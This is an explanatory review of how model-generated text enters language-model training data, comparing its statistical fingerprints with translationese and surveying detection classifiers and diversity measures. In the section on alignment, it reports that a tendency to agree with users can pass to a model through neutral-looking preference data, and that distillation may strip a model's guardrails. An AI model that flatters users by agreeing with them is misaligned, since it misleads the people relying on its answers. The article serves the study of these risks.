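# Detectable fingerprints of model-generated text in training data and their consequences for alignment

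## How model-generated text enters training data, and why it is compared with translation

A growing share of the text used to train language models is written by language models. Developers generate some of it deliberately, by having one model write lessons or sample conversations to train the next. Some enters by accident, when a web crawler collects a page that somebody drafted with a chatbot. Model-generated text is text that a language model wrote or substantially rewrote, and it counts as synthetic data once someone trains a model on it, intentionally or not.

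Model-generated text tends to carry a fingerprint, a statistical regularity that a reader may not notice but that lets a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) tell one source of text from another. The practical worry is that a new model trained on the text may also learn other traits from it. A fondness for certain adjectives is only a matter of taste, but a habit of agreeing with whatever the user says affects alignment, which means whether a model's behaviour and values are those that its developers and users intend.

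### Training stages, distributions and tails

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it gives a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying these gives the probability of a whole text:

p(x₁ … xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

This is what it means for a model to learn a probability distribution over text. The model generates text by drawing a token according to these probabilities, appending it to the text so far, and repeating.

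Pretraining is the first and by far the longest stage. The developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. The Allen Institute for AI, a US nonprofit, publishes its training data, so its models are a convenient example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" on material chosen for skills such as mathematics and code, then 50 or 100 billion tokens to get the model used to long documents.

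A pretrained model can continue any text but does not reliably answer questions. Fine-tuning addresses this by applying the same training method to requests paired with good answers, about 2.3 million pairs for the smaller reasoning version of Olmo 3. Preference training then takes two answers to the same request and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. Many developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own attempts, a program checks them (by running the code, for example), and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. The order varies. *Represented but misread* (2026), which compares models before and after these later stages, lists preference training before reinforcement learning for OLMo 2 and after it for the Swiss model Apertus.

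Model-generated text can enter at each of these stages. In Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, some requests came from real chatbot users, but the Chinese models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 wrote most of the answers. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote the tests used to filter the Python answers. In the preference pairs, the better answer came from Alibaba's Qwen3 32B and the worse one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B.

Why should a new model copy the fingerprint along with the content? The pretraining objective gives a reason. Write q for the distribution that the training text comes from and p for the model's own. Pretraining minimizes the average of −log p(x) over texts x drawn from q, and that average splits into two parts:

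average of −log p(x) = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

H(q) is the entropy of the data, which training cannot change. KL(q ‖ p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch that is never negative and is zero only when p equals q. The best possible model by this standard therefore reproduces the data's whole distribution, including any habits in the text. If a share λ of the text comes from an earlier model with distribution m, and the rest comes from people with distribution h, then q = (1 − λ)h + λm. The ideal model would match this mixture and reproduce the earlier model's quirks in proportion to λ. In practice, training falls short of this ideal, and later stages are designed to move the model away from q. The formula therefore gives a reason to expect some inheritance, but experiments are needed to measure how much occurs.

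Any distribution over language has a low-probability tail of rare words, verb endings, sentence patterns and opinions. *Losing our Tail* (Vanmassenhove, 2025) gives the example of "disperse" and "eloquent", which are far less frequent than "the" but are correct English and ordinary in some settings. Each item is rare, but there are a great many of them, and together they make up much of what a language can express. They are also the first to go missing from a finite sample. These omissions are the starting point for model collapse, the loss of the tail, and later of quality, when models are repeatedly trained on model output.

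### The routes into a training set

Model-generated text can enter training data through web crawls without anyone choosing to include it. Pretraining corpora come largely from archives of crawled pages, and Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. These pages are not labeled, so whoever assembles the corpus does not know which model was used, what the prompt was, or whether the model wrote the whole page or edited one paragraph. Visokay and colleagues conclude that earlier models increasingly shape the conventions, style and norms of newer ones.

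Developers also make synthetic data themselves. *BeyondWeb* (2025) describes a "data wall", a shortage of dense, informative web text that emerged as training sets grew into the trillions of tokens. One remedy is to have a model rewrite existing pages. The largest documented example is probably Trinity Large, a model from the US company Arcee AI. According to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026), the data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for the project, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web documents. DatologyAI picked good pages and had models turn them into question-and-answer form, give them a more instructive tone, or rearrange them to carry more information per line. Trinity Large trained on 17 trillion tokens, drawn from a 20-trillion-token mix that also included curated web data. *How Can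 We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) introduces FinePhrase, a public dataset of 486 billion rephrased tokens.

In rewriting, a person supplied the facts and a model supplied the wording, but when a model writes a textbook, it can supply the facts too. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) gave a model little more than keywords from web pages and asked for textbook chapters, so most of the content came from the model. For *Beyond Rephrasing*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), from the Chinese company Tencent and two universities, used a method between these two. They started from a list of more than 15,000 disciplines. A model wrote search queries for each discipline, the queries retrieved passages from an existing corpus, and a clustering program sorted the passages into subtopics. A model then planned tables of contents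 for four audiences in four styles, and another wrote each section using ten retrieved passages. This produced 686,000 books, totaling 32 billion tokens. When these replaced the ordinary books in a training mix, the average score on 28 benchmarks rose by 1.09 points. The gain is modest, but it came from changing only 8% of the mix, so developers are unlikely to give up the practice.

Model-written dialogue can even replace the later training stages altogether. *It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a dataset from the French company PleIAs and academic partners. It contains almost 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers, most of it built from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. The models that PleIAs trained on it get no separate fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, because the pretraining text already contains the format of a conversation. In a finding that bears directly on fingerprints,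 the questions collapsed into a narrow range of phrasings and formats when the team prompted a single large model with rotating instructions. The team had to train a dedicated question-writing model and vary its questions by randomly choosing features such as the type, difficulty and imagined user.

The remaining route is distillation, in which one model, the student, is trained on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. In the strict form, the student is trained on the teacher's full set of probabilities for each token. An outsider who pays for access to a commercial model normally gets only finished text and trains the student on that, so the formula above applies with the teacher's text in place of the data. Distillation is common practice, and Olmo 3, for example, was fine-tuned on teacher-generated answers.

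Distillation is also the subject of a dispute between governments. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique but object to the scale and the unauthorized access. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Anthropic had earlier reported 16 million exchanges between Chinese labs and its own model, Claude. Some details of the advisory call for caution. It dates a DeepSeek campaign from late 2024 to mid-2025 but lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the teachers, and both came out after mid-2025. Even if such details are wrong, a student's developer may not disclose which model was the teacher, and anyone who later trains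 on the student's text will then be uncertain about it too.

### Why the origin of text could matter to alignment

The data developers delete is the clearest evidence that they expect models to inherit unwanted traits from model-generated text. Ettinger and colleagues removed fine-tuning examples that mentioned other model developers, and before training the larger model they removed answers in which the model claimed to be something other than Olmo. They also removed reasoning that contained too many Chinese characters or reflected "Chinese political values" too heavily. This filtering is a precaution that doesn't measure inheritance, and it catches only what developers thought to look for.

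A corpus can shape behaviour even when every sentence in it is true. In SYNTH, each question starts from a passage that contains the answer, so a model trained only on these questions would learn that questions always have confident answers. PleIAs therefore made 20% of the question-and-answer examples end in a refusal, a correction or a hedge. The opposite concern is that a student model fails to pick up its teacher's good behaviour. *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (Axios, 2026) reports a claim by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, that distillation can strip away a model's guardrails. This is plausible because a student that only saw its teacher solve programming problems has had no examples of the teacher declining a dangerous request.

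A more troubling possibility is that models inherit a behaviour from text unrelated to it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a tendency to agree with the user can pass through preference data that appears neutral. If the finding holds up, a person inspecting such data document by document would find nothing to remove.

A fingerprint is not harmful in itself. A model could learn nothing worse than a stiff style from text that is easy to recognize as machine-made, and it could still pick up a bad habit from text that no detector flags. Whether detectability and inherited behaviour are correlated is an open empirical question, and much of the argument about synthetic data depends on it.

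### The comparison with translation

A translation can be correct in every sentence and still differ statistically from text first written in the same language. For example, a translator might always choose the everyday word where a native author would choose a rarer one about one time in twenty. No single choice is a mistake, but over a few hundred pages the difference in word counts becomes detectable. Linguists call the features that distinguish translated text translationese, and they were naming and testing these features long before anyone needed to detect model-generated text. Their work offers a way to think about model-generated text, which can also be fluent and accurate yet differ statistically from human writing.

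Machine translation is a closer comparison, because its developers were training systems on machine output years before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. In back-translation, a standard technique since the mid-2010s, developers building a German-to-English system have an existing system translate ordinary English text into German, then train the new system on the resulting pairs. Machine translations also accumulated on the web, where crawlers collected them as if they were ordinary text. Shterionov, van Helleman and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Diversity and Homogenisation in Generative AI Translation*, point to evidence that machine translations may form a large fraction of the available web text in languages with few resources. They describe machine translation as an early case of the loss of diversity now discussed for language models in general, since translation systems already favoured frequent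 words and forms over rare ones.

The comparison with translation has limits. In back-translation, the machine-made German is only the input, and the system learns to produce the English side, which people wrote. A model pretrained on synthetic textbooks or dialogues learns to produce the machine-made text itself, so it can pick up the fingerprint much more directly. (PleIAs uses the term "back-translation" for SYNTH because the process works backwards from a passage to a question, but models wrote both the questions and the answers.) Translation also always has a source text that fixes the meaning. A rephrased web page has one too, so the analogy fits it well. For a textbook generated from a few keywords, the closest thing to a source is the prompt, and for a crawled page even the prompt is unknown.

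### What someone judging a corpus has to find out

Most of the questions lean on the answers to earlier ones, which suggests an order:

1. Can correct, fluent text give away its origin at all, and what tests show it? Translation is the case with the longest record.
2. How does model-generated text differ from human text, in vocabulary, grammar and structure?
3. Did a model write this particular document, and how often does the detector get that wrong in each direction?
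4. What share of the whole corpus is model-generated? Counting the flagged documents gives a misleading number unless one corrects for the detector's errors.
5. What should repeated training on model output do to a distribution, mathematically, and does it matter whether new text replaces the old or joins it?
6. What happens to actual language when researchers retrain models over several generations?
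7. Do style, opinions and values converge between models, or between the people who use them?
8. Which behaviours does a student take over from its teacher, including through text that looks harmless?
9. Should the model-generated text stay in the training set, and if so, how much of it and in what form?

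## Telling translated text from original text

The earliest evidence that correct, fluent text can reveal its origin comes from Swedish fiction. *Translationese in Swedish novels translated from English* (Gellerstam, 1986) compared novels translated from English with texts originally written in Swedish and called the statistical differences between them translationese.

The translation scholar Gideon Toury later proposed two laws to explain such differences. The law of interference holds that the source text leaves traces in the translation. The law of growing standardization holds that translators push the text towards the accepted norms of the target language. In 1993 another translation scholar, Mona Baker, made the stronger claim that some features, the supposed translation universals, turn up in translations from any source language and cannot be explained by interference. She suggested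 looking for them by comparing translations from many languages with original texts in the target language, leaving the source texts aside.

Four hypotheses came out of this work, and Baker's universals cover all but interference.

- Simplification is the use of a narrower vocabulary or simpler structure than in comparable original text. A translator who meets the French verb "tergiverser" might write "The minister delayed", where an English journalist would have written "The minister dithered".
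- Explicitation means spelling out what the source leaves implied. "Il pleuvait. Nous sommes restés" has no linking word, but the translation might read "It was raining, so we stayed."
- Normalization is overuse of the most conventional forms of the target language. Wintner (2016), in *Translationese Between Human and Machine Translation*, gives the example of a German text that repeats the phrase "ein kaltes Herz" (a cold heart). The French translation has "un cœur insensible" the first time and "Avez-vous vraiment un cœur de glace?" the second, because good French style avoids repetition.
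- Interference is the trace of the source language. "Man ist zufrieden" becomes "One is satisfied", and so "one is" turns up too often in English translated from German. Interference can also make a word too rare. Translators into German underuse the particle "doch", which has no simple equivalent in many other languages.

### How a classifier tests for translationese

Human readers are not much help in testing these ideas. Tirkkonen-Condit, in *Translationese*, asked people to pick out the translations in a set of texts, and they could not readily do it. Their guesses seemed to depend on how many expressions peculiar to the target language a text contained. Researchers got further with classifiers, which they build in five steps:

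1. They assemble a comparable corpus, meaning originals and translations in the same language, matched for genre, subject and date. The records of the European Parliament are a favourite source, since members speak many languages and native speakers of English translate the edited transcripts.
2. They cut both halves into chunks of equal length, often about 2,000 words.
3. They turn each chunk into a list of numbers that carries as little information about the topic as possible.
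4. They give a learning program the lists for most of the chunks, labeled "original" or "translated", and the program gives each number a weight.
5. They test the weights on chunks that the program has not seen. In ten-fold cross-validation they split the chunks into ten parts and repeat the exercise ten times, holding out a different part each time.

The third step matters most because a classifier that could use every word might learn that texts mentioning Helsinki are usually translations from Finnish. It could then identify translations by their subject without detecting any effect of translation on the language. One remedy is to count only function words, such as "the", "of", "which" and "therefore". *On the Similarities Between Native, Non-native and Translated Texts* (Rabinovich, Nisioi and colleagues, 2016) gives two reasons: function words depend less on the subject than other words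 do, and they are so frequent that authors are thought to choose them unconsciously. Another remedy is to replace each word with its part of speech and count sequences of three. "Must be taken" and "should be given" both become "modal verb, base verb, participle", a sequence typical of translations into English.

For the fourth step, a common choice is logistic regression. If f₁ to f₃₀₀ are the frequencies of 300 function words in a chunk, the program looks for weights w₁ to w₃₀₀ and a constant b that make this formula agree with the labels:

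P(translated) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁f₁ + … + w₃₀₀f₃₀₀))

The classifier tends to give positive weights to words that are more common in translations and negative weights to words that are more common in originals. Each word is only weak evidence, but combining 300 of them can make the classification nearly certain.

Baroni and Bernardini (2006), in *A new approach to the study of translationese*, used a related method, the support vector machine, which finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes. Their corpus of Italian articles on geopolitics contained about 2 million tokens of original Italian and 900,000 of translation, according to an earlier paper on the project, *Spotting translationese* (Bernardini and Baroni, 2005). The combined classifiers labeled 86.7% of the test texts correctly. They found 83.3% of the translations (their recall), and 89.3% of the texts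 they flagged were translations (their precision). These three figures imply that they wrongly flagged about 10% of the originals. The classifiers scored well above the average of ten people, five of them professional translators.

Koppel and Ordan (2011), in *Translationese and Its Dialects*, got a higher score with less information. Their data consisted of 1,000 chunks of original English from the European Parliament and 200 chunks translated into English from each of Finnish, French, German, Italian and Spanish. Their classifier distinguished original from translated text with 96.7% accuracy using only the frequencies of 300 function words. A second classifier, given only the translations, identified the source language with 92.7% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. It correctly classified 192 of the 200 chunks translated from Finnish but only 161 of the 200 from French, mistaking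 most of the other French chunks for Italian or Spanish.

These scores apply to long chunks. Kunilovskaya (2026), in *Translationese as a Rational Response to Translation Task Difficulty*, tested classifiers on the same kind of parliamentary material, using grammatical features. The classifiers scored between 74% and 84% on whole documents of a few hundred words, on a measure that combines precision and recall. On segments of about a sentence, they scored only 56% to 61%, where guessing would score about 50%. The different features explain part of the gap between these scores and Koppel and Ordan's, but a fingerprint made of small differences in frequency needs a fair amount of text to show up.

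### Measuring the diversity of a vocabulary

Simplification is the easiest of the four hypotheses to turn into a number. The oldest measure is the type-token ratio:

TTR = V / N

N is the number of words (tokens), and V is the number of different words (types). The ratio V/N falls as a text gets longer, because common words like "the" and "of" keep recurring, so it fairly compares only texts of equal length. Two other measures are less sensitive to length.

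MTLD, the "measure of textual lexical diversity", is the average length of a stretch of text over which the type-token ratio (TTR) stays above a threshold, usually 0.72. The program reads word by word, ends a stretch when the TTR drops below the threshold, and starts a new one at the next word. A leftover piece at the end counts as a fraction of a stretch, (1 − TTR) / (1 − threshold). The program then divides the number of words by the number of stretches and averages the results of a forward and a backward reading.

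Yule's K, named after the statistician Udny Yule, measures repetition instead:

K = 10,000 × (Σf² − N) / N²

Here f is the number of times a given word occurs, and the sum runs over all distinct words. K divided by 10,000 is roughly the chance that two words picked at random from the text are the same, so a high K means low diversity, the reverse of the other two measures.

Take two sentences of twelve words each:

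A. The committee approved the report and then the council approved the report.

B. The committee approved the report and then the council endorsed it too.

Sentence A has seven different words. "The" occurs four times, "approved" and "report" twice each, and four words once, so Σf² = 16 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 28. Sentence B has ten different words. "The" occurs three times and nine words once, so Σf² = 9 + 9 = 18. For MTLD, the ratio in A drops below 0.72 at the tenth word (seven different words out of ten). The two remaining words differ from each other, so they add nothing, and the result is 12 / 1 = 12. In B the ratio never drops below 0.72. It ends at 10/12, which counts as 0.167 / 0.28 = 0.595 of a stretch, so the result is 12 / 0.595 = 20.2. Reading backwards gives the same values.

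| Measure | Sentence A | Sentence B |
|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| MTLD | 12.0 | 20.2 |
| Yule's K | 1,111 | 417 |

All three measures rank B as more diverse. The example only shows the arithmetic, because the values mean little for sentences this short.

### Which hypotheses survived

A high accuracy shows that some difference exists, but not which of the four hypotheses explains it. Volansky (2012), in *On the Features of Translationese*, a master's thesis that grew into a 2015 article with Noam Ordan and Shuly Wintner, took 32 features that translation scholars had suggested and trained a separate classifier on each. The corpus had 4 million tokens of original English from the European Parliament and 400,000 translated from each of ten languages. Wintner lists the accuracies, which are to be read against the 50% of a coin toss:

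| Hypothesis | Accuracy by feature |
|---|---|
| Simplification | Average frequency rank of the words 69–77%; three versions of the type-token ratio 72–76%; word length 66%; sentence length 65%; share of the most frequent words 64%; syllables per word 61%; lexical density 53% |
| Explicitation | Linking words 81%; three measures of how a text names people and things 54–58% |
| Normalization | Number of strongly associated word pairs 66%; repetition 55%; average association of word pairs 52%; contractions 50% |
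| Interference | Function words in context 100%; character sequences 85–100%; part-of-speech sequences 90–98%; words at the start and end of sentences 97%; prefixes and suffixes 80% |
| Other | Function words 96%; punctuation 80–85%; pronouns 77%; passive verbs 65% |

Normalization did worst. Contractions and repetitions are rare in parliamentary records, so the corpus gave those two features little chance. The result for word pairs is harder to explain away. The researchers used pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance:

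PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ]

Original English had more word pairs with a PMI above zero than translations did, including "stand idly", "stand firm" and "stand trial". This is the opposite of what we would expect if translators overused stock phrases. Rabinovich and colleagues found the same pattern with idioms. "Red tape" and "figure out" appeared dozens of times in speeches by native speakers and never in the translations.

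The evidence for simplification was mixed. Translations had a narrower vocabulary, as the hypothesis predicts, but lexical density (the balance of content words and function words) was almost useless for identifying them. Sentence length helped a little, but translations had longer sentences, not the shorter ones scholars had expected. Results on other texts have supported the hypothesis more strongly. Ilisei, Inkpen and colleagues (2010) reached 97.62% accuracy on technical texts in Spanish, and Volansky notes that vocabulary diversity was their most informative feature. But their classifier also used part-of-speech counts, so simplification can't account for the whole result.

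Explicitation rests almost entirely on linking words. "Moreover" was 17.5 times as frequent in the translations as in the originals, and "thus" four times.

Wintner concludes that interference dominates the other kinds of translationese. The table seems to support this, but the comparison is not quite fair, because sentence length gives a classifier one number per chunk, whereas part-of-speech sequences give it hundreds or thousands. Using only the 300 most frequent sequences still gave 96% accuracy, but that is still many more numbers than sentence length provides. The categories also overlap. Among the words at the start and end of sentences, one of the best clues was an opening "But", which was 2.25 times as common in original English. The table counts this under interference, but Wintner attributes it to translators following an old schoolroom rule against starting sentences with "But",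 which would make it normalization.

### Whether the fingerprint is universal

Koppel and Ordan tested Baker's claim directly. They trained a classifier to tell original English from English translated from one language, then tried it on translations from another. Its accuracy would hold up if translationese were the same for every source language, but would drop to about 50% if translationese were all interference.

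Classifiers trained on translations from one language and tested on translations from another were more accurate when the two languages were closely related. Accuracy was 84.5% to 91.5% among French, Italian and Spanish, and 68.5% to 83.3% when German was paired with one of these three. A classifier trained on translations from Finnish scored 97.3% on translations from Finnish but only 56% on translations from Italian or Spanish. Word frequencies that help identify translations from one language can be misleading for another. For example, "me" is rare in English translated from Finnish (0.03% of words, against 0.15% in original English), so a classifier trained on Finnish treats it as evidence of an original. In translations from German, "me" makes up 0.20% of words, more than in original English, so the classifier counts it toward the wrong answer.

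The classifier that scored 96.7% worked across all five languages. Koppel and Ordan argue that it could succeed only through features that the languages share. Volansky objects that three of the five are Romance languages, which already resemble each other. The argument also has a logical gap, because a classifier with 300 weights can combine signs of French with signs of Finnish without finding anything common to both.

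Koppel and Ordan found better evidence for a shared core in a follow-up that used only 20 function words, the ten most typical of translations in general and the ten most typical of originals. Accuracy rose above 80% even between Finnish and the other languages. They chose the words using separate chunks of text, but those chunks included all five languages, so the follow-up did not test the method on an unseen language. They also found some of the same patterns in newspaper articles translated from Greek, Hebrew and Korean. Compared with originals, "the" was about 12% more frequent in the parliamentary translations and about 15% more frequent in the newspaper translations. "Therefore" was nearly twice as frequent in the parliamentary translations and almost three times as frequent in the newspaper translations.

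A few tendencies seem to hold across languages, but most of what makes these classifiers accurate does not. For model-generated text, the closest equivalent of a source language is the model that wrote it, so a classifier that is 97% accurate on one model's text may not be as accurate on another's.

### Why translators leave a fingerprint

Non-native speakers share some of these habits with translators. Rabinovich and colleagues compared three kinds of English from the European Parliament: speeches by native speakers, speeches by fluent non-native speakers, and translations. A classifier could tell all three apart. But when a program sorted the unlabeled texts into two groups, it put the translations with the non-native speeches. Both had a poorer vocabulary and fewer idioms than the native speeches, and both used "moreover" about four times as often. This is surprising because the translators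 were native English speakers, but like the non-native speakers, they were handling two languages at once.

Kunilovskaya turns this into a testable account: translationese is a way of coping with a difficult task. When a passage is hard, a translator concentrates on preserving the content and settles for less natural wording. To test this, Kunilovskaya trained a classifier on grammatical features and took the probability it gave to "translation" as a score of how translated each segment looked. A regression then tried to predict the score from measures of difficulty. One of these was the complexity of the source sentence. Another was the entropy of the possible translations:

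H(T | S) = −Σ P(t | S) · log₂ P(t | S)

P(t | S) is the share of cases in which translators render the source word S as t. A word that they always translate the same way has an entropy of 0 bits, and a word with two equally common translations has an entropy of 1 bit. Words with higher entropy are presumably harder to translate.

Task difficulty explained between 6% and 21% of the variation in the scores. It worked best as an explanation for written translation from English into German, and less well from German into English. Source complexity and entropy were the strongest predictors. Some of the unexplained variation must be noise, since the classifier behind the scores was barely better than chance on single segments. A more serious problem is that several relations reversed in simultaneous interpreting, where complex source sentences went with output that looked less translated. Kunilovskaya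 suggests that interpreters under pressure simplify more, which is plausible, but an explanation that fits both results needs a test that could prove it wrong. For now, task difficulty looks like one cause among several.

### When a classifier learns the topic instead

Highly accurate classifiers can be misleading. Volansky describes a 2011 experiment by Marius Popescu on 214 books, mostly from the nineteenth century. About half were by British and American authors, and the rest were translations from French and German. The classifier counted sequences of five characters and scored between 99.53% and 100% in cross-validation. Popescu then trained it on British books and translations from French, and tested it on American books and translations from German. Accuracy fell to 45.83%, worse than a coin toss. It rose to 77.08% when Popescu used the French originals to remove proper names, so much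 of the classifier's earlier accuracy had come from recognizing names.

Volansky made this mistake deliberately as a sanity check. Classifiers that counted the words themselves, with no attempt to remove the topic, scored 100%. Kunilovskaya likewise warns that character sequences and neural embeddings (the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text) can reflect properties of a text that are unrelated to translation.

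Restricting a classifier to function words doesn't remove the effect of genre, because genres differ in grammar as well as in subject. Wintner reports results for three collections: European Parliament debates, Canadian Parliament debates and literary classics. A function-word classifier scored 96% to 98% within each collection, but only 56% to 64% when trained on one and tested on another. Classifiers trained on one parliament did no better on the other parliament than on the literary classics. The source languages differed too, so genre may not explain the whole drop. But the setting of a text affects its word counts much more than translation does. When a program sorted an unlabeled mixture of the two parliaments into two groups, it separated Europe from Canada with 93.7% accuracy and did no better than chance at separating translations from originals.

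Ordinary cross-validation can't reveal this weakness, since the held-out chunks come from the same collection as the training chunks. They may even come from the same debate, because Koppel and Ordan cut their corpus without regard to speech boundaries. Kunilovskaya kept all segments of a document on the same side of the split, which is safer. Holding out an entire genre, author or source language is a more demanding test. A detector of model-generated text should be tested the same way, because if all the human examples are news articles and all the machine examples are chatbot answers, it can score very well just by recognizing news.

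When a collection mixes genres, it can help to sort the texts by genre first and then look for translations within each group. Wintner reports that this raised the accuracy of sorting without labels from 60.7% to 79.4% on a mixture of European debates and novels. With all three collections mixed, accuracy barely rose, from 66.8% to 67.5%.

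## Describing how model-generated text differs from human text

Some of the four hypotheses about translated text fit model-generated text better than others. Researchers have applied translation scholars' measures of simplification and interference to machine output. Normalization fits more loosely. Several studies document words and phrases that models overuse, but treating this overuse as normalization is an imperfect interpretation. Explicitation has the least evidence. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin et al., 2025) reports that the phrases most typical of particular chatbots are often transitions such as "overall", but it compared chatbots with each other rather than with people.

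### Simplification in machine translation

Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Way (2019), in *Lost in Translation*, trained systems to translate English into French and Spanish, using about 1.5 million sentence pairs per language from the European Parliament. They built three kinds: a phrase-based system, which assembles sentences from a table of phrase pairs, a recurrent neural network, and a Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Then they had each system translate about half a million new sentences and compared the results with the human versions. For French:

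| Version | Type-token ratio × 1,000 | Yule's I | MTLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5.70 | 33.7 | 124.2 |
| Phrase-based | 4.80 | 21.1 | 113.9 |
| Recurrent network | 2.20 | 4.5 | 106.1 |
| Transformer | 2.60 | 6.5 | 119.0 |

Yule's I is an inverted form of Yule's K, so a higher value means more diversity. The type-token ratios are tiny because the texts run to millions of words. Every system scored below the human version on every measure, but the size of the drop varied between measures. The Transformer's type-token ratio was 54% lower than the human one, while its MTLD was only 4% lower. This is probably because MTLD is calculated over stretches of about a hundred words, and losing words that should appear once in a million has little effect on stretches that short.

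When a Transformer translated its own training sentences into French in a 2019 experiment, about two-thirds of the distinct words in the human version never appeared in its output. Nearly all of the missing words were rare. This result overstates the problem, because the 2019 systems could output only whole words, whereas modern ones build rare words out of smaller pieces. *Machine Translationese* (Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Gwilliam, 2021) repeated the experiment with word pieces. The Transformer's shortfall in type-token ratio (distinct words divided by total words) relative to the human version shrank from 63% to 31% on the French training sentences. Words outside the 2,000 most common made up 11.8% of its French, compared with 13.6% of the human version.

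The 2021 study also measured morphology, the different forms that one word can take. For each word it computed the entropy of its forms, the same measure that Kunilovskaya applied to possible translations, but with natural logarithms. For the French word for "president", entropy dropped from 0.181 in the human version to 0.139 in the Transformer's. The masculine "président" barely changed, from 93,774 occurrences to 92,946, but the feminine "présidente" fell from 1,490 to 617, and the feminine plural fell from eight to zero. English "president" has no gender, so when the text doesn't show who is meant, a system does best by choosing the more common form, and some women are translated as men. Averaged over all French words with at least two forms, entropy fell only from 0.752 to 0.731, so a small average loss can hide larger losses in individual words.

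Human editing doesn't necessarily fix this. Vanmassenhove and colleagues summarize work by Antonio Toral (2019), who examined 18 systems and six language pairs. He found that machine translations edited by people were still simpler, more conventional and closer to the source than translations people made from scratch.

One cause is the way systems choose words. Suppose translators render some word as A 60% of the time, as B 30% and as C 10%. A system that has learned these shares perfectly will still write A every time if it always outputs the most probable option. Chatbots usually draw at random instead, with a setting called temperature, T, that controls how strongly the draw favours probable words:

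p_T(w) = p(w)^(1/T) / Σ p(v)^(1/T)

If a model assigns probabilities of 60, 30 and 10% to three candidate words, A, B and C, sampling at a temperature (T) of 1 leaves those probabilities unchanged. At T = 0.5 they become 78, 20 and 2%, and as T approaches zero, A's probability approaches 100%. In *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?* (2024), Guo, Conia and colleagues report that raising the temperature from 0.3 to 0.9 brought the vocabulary of every model they tested closer to that of human writers.

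Large language models lose less than the older translation systems did, and sometimes nothing measurable. Shterionov and colleagues had four models translate 1,000 English sentences each from news, poetry and literature into Dutch. These are the MTLD scores:

| Dutch version | News | Poetry | Literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 103.2 | 182.6 | 131.4 |
| mBART (an older model) | 97.2 | 122.8 | 117.0 |
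| Jamba 1.5 Large | 103.9 | 152.2 | 127.0 |
| GPT-4o | 100.8 | 159.2 | 127.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 104.2 | 162.4 | 132.5 |

In literature, the three newer models had slightly higher type-token ratios and values of Yule's I than the human version, and DeepSeek R1 also had a higher MTLD. In news, the human version scored higher on the first two measures and about the same on MTLD. The gap was by far the widest in poetry, but that comparison is unfair because the Dutch poems were the originals and the English ones were translations, so the models' translations were compared with original poems rather than human translations.

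Temperature can't explain the whole pattern, because Jamba ran at a temperature of zero and still came close to the human version in news and literature. The most likely word depends on the sentence, so a system that always picks the most likely word can still use many different words.

### Why a varied text can belong to a narrow output

Shterionov and colleagues warn that comparing one machine text with one human text can mislead. A model has learned from many writers, so one of its texts may show more variety than one person's. But all of the model's texts draw on the same training, while different people have different writing habits.

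Entropy makes the point exact. For a set of texts of equal length,

H(all texts together) = average H(one text) + D

Here H is the entropy of the word frequencies, and D, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much those frequencies differ between texts. If ten people each write a text using four words equally often, and no two people share a word, each text has an entropy of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The ten texts combined have an entropy of log₂ 40 ≈ 5.3 bits, so D is 5.3 − 2 = 3.3 bits. If a model instead writes ten texts that all use the same eight words equally often, each text has an entropy of log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The ten texts combined also have 3 bits, so D is zero. The model's texts are much less varied as a collection than the people's, even though each one is more varied individually.

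It is unclear whether this explains the Dutch literature scores, because the human text was an extract from a corpus, not one author's text, and each model supplied only one translation. A proper test would collect many translations of the same passages, from many translators and from repeated runs of each model. Either way, anyone judging a training corpus should measure diversity across the whole collection as well as within documents, since a model trained on it learns from all the texts together.

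### Normalization and excess words

In the 2019 study, Vanmassenhove and colleagues examined Spanish translations of the English word "picture". The human version used "imagen" most often, but also "imágenes", "visión", "foto", "fotografías" and others. Every system used "imagen" even more often, and the least common choices disappeared. This is normalization as translation scholars define it, and also simplification, since the most common word can only gain a larger share if the others lose theirs.

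Normalization and simplification both predict a preference for common words, which doesn't fully fit the best-known habit of chatbots in English. Shterionov and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kobak and colleagues of millions of abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. The study found that words such as "delve", "crucial" and "significant" abruptly became more frequent after ChatGPT appeared. Because the evidence is the timing of the change, nobody has to know which abstracts a model helped to write. "Crucial" and "significant" were already stock words of scientific prose, so their overuse could pass for normalization. But a translator who normalized would have replaced "delve", which was not a stock word, with "examine". Models evidently overuse some words that are not the most common choices.

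People may be picking up the words that models favour. Shterionov and colleagues also cite evidence that words associated with AI are becoming more frequent in human speech, including conference talks. As more people say "delve", the word becomes less useful for identifying who wrote a text.

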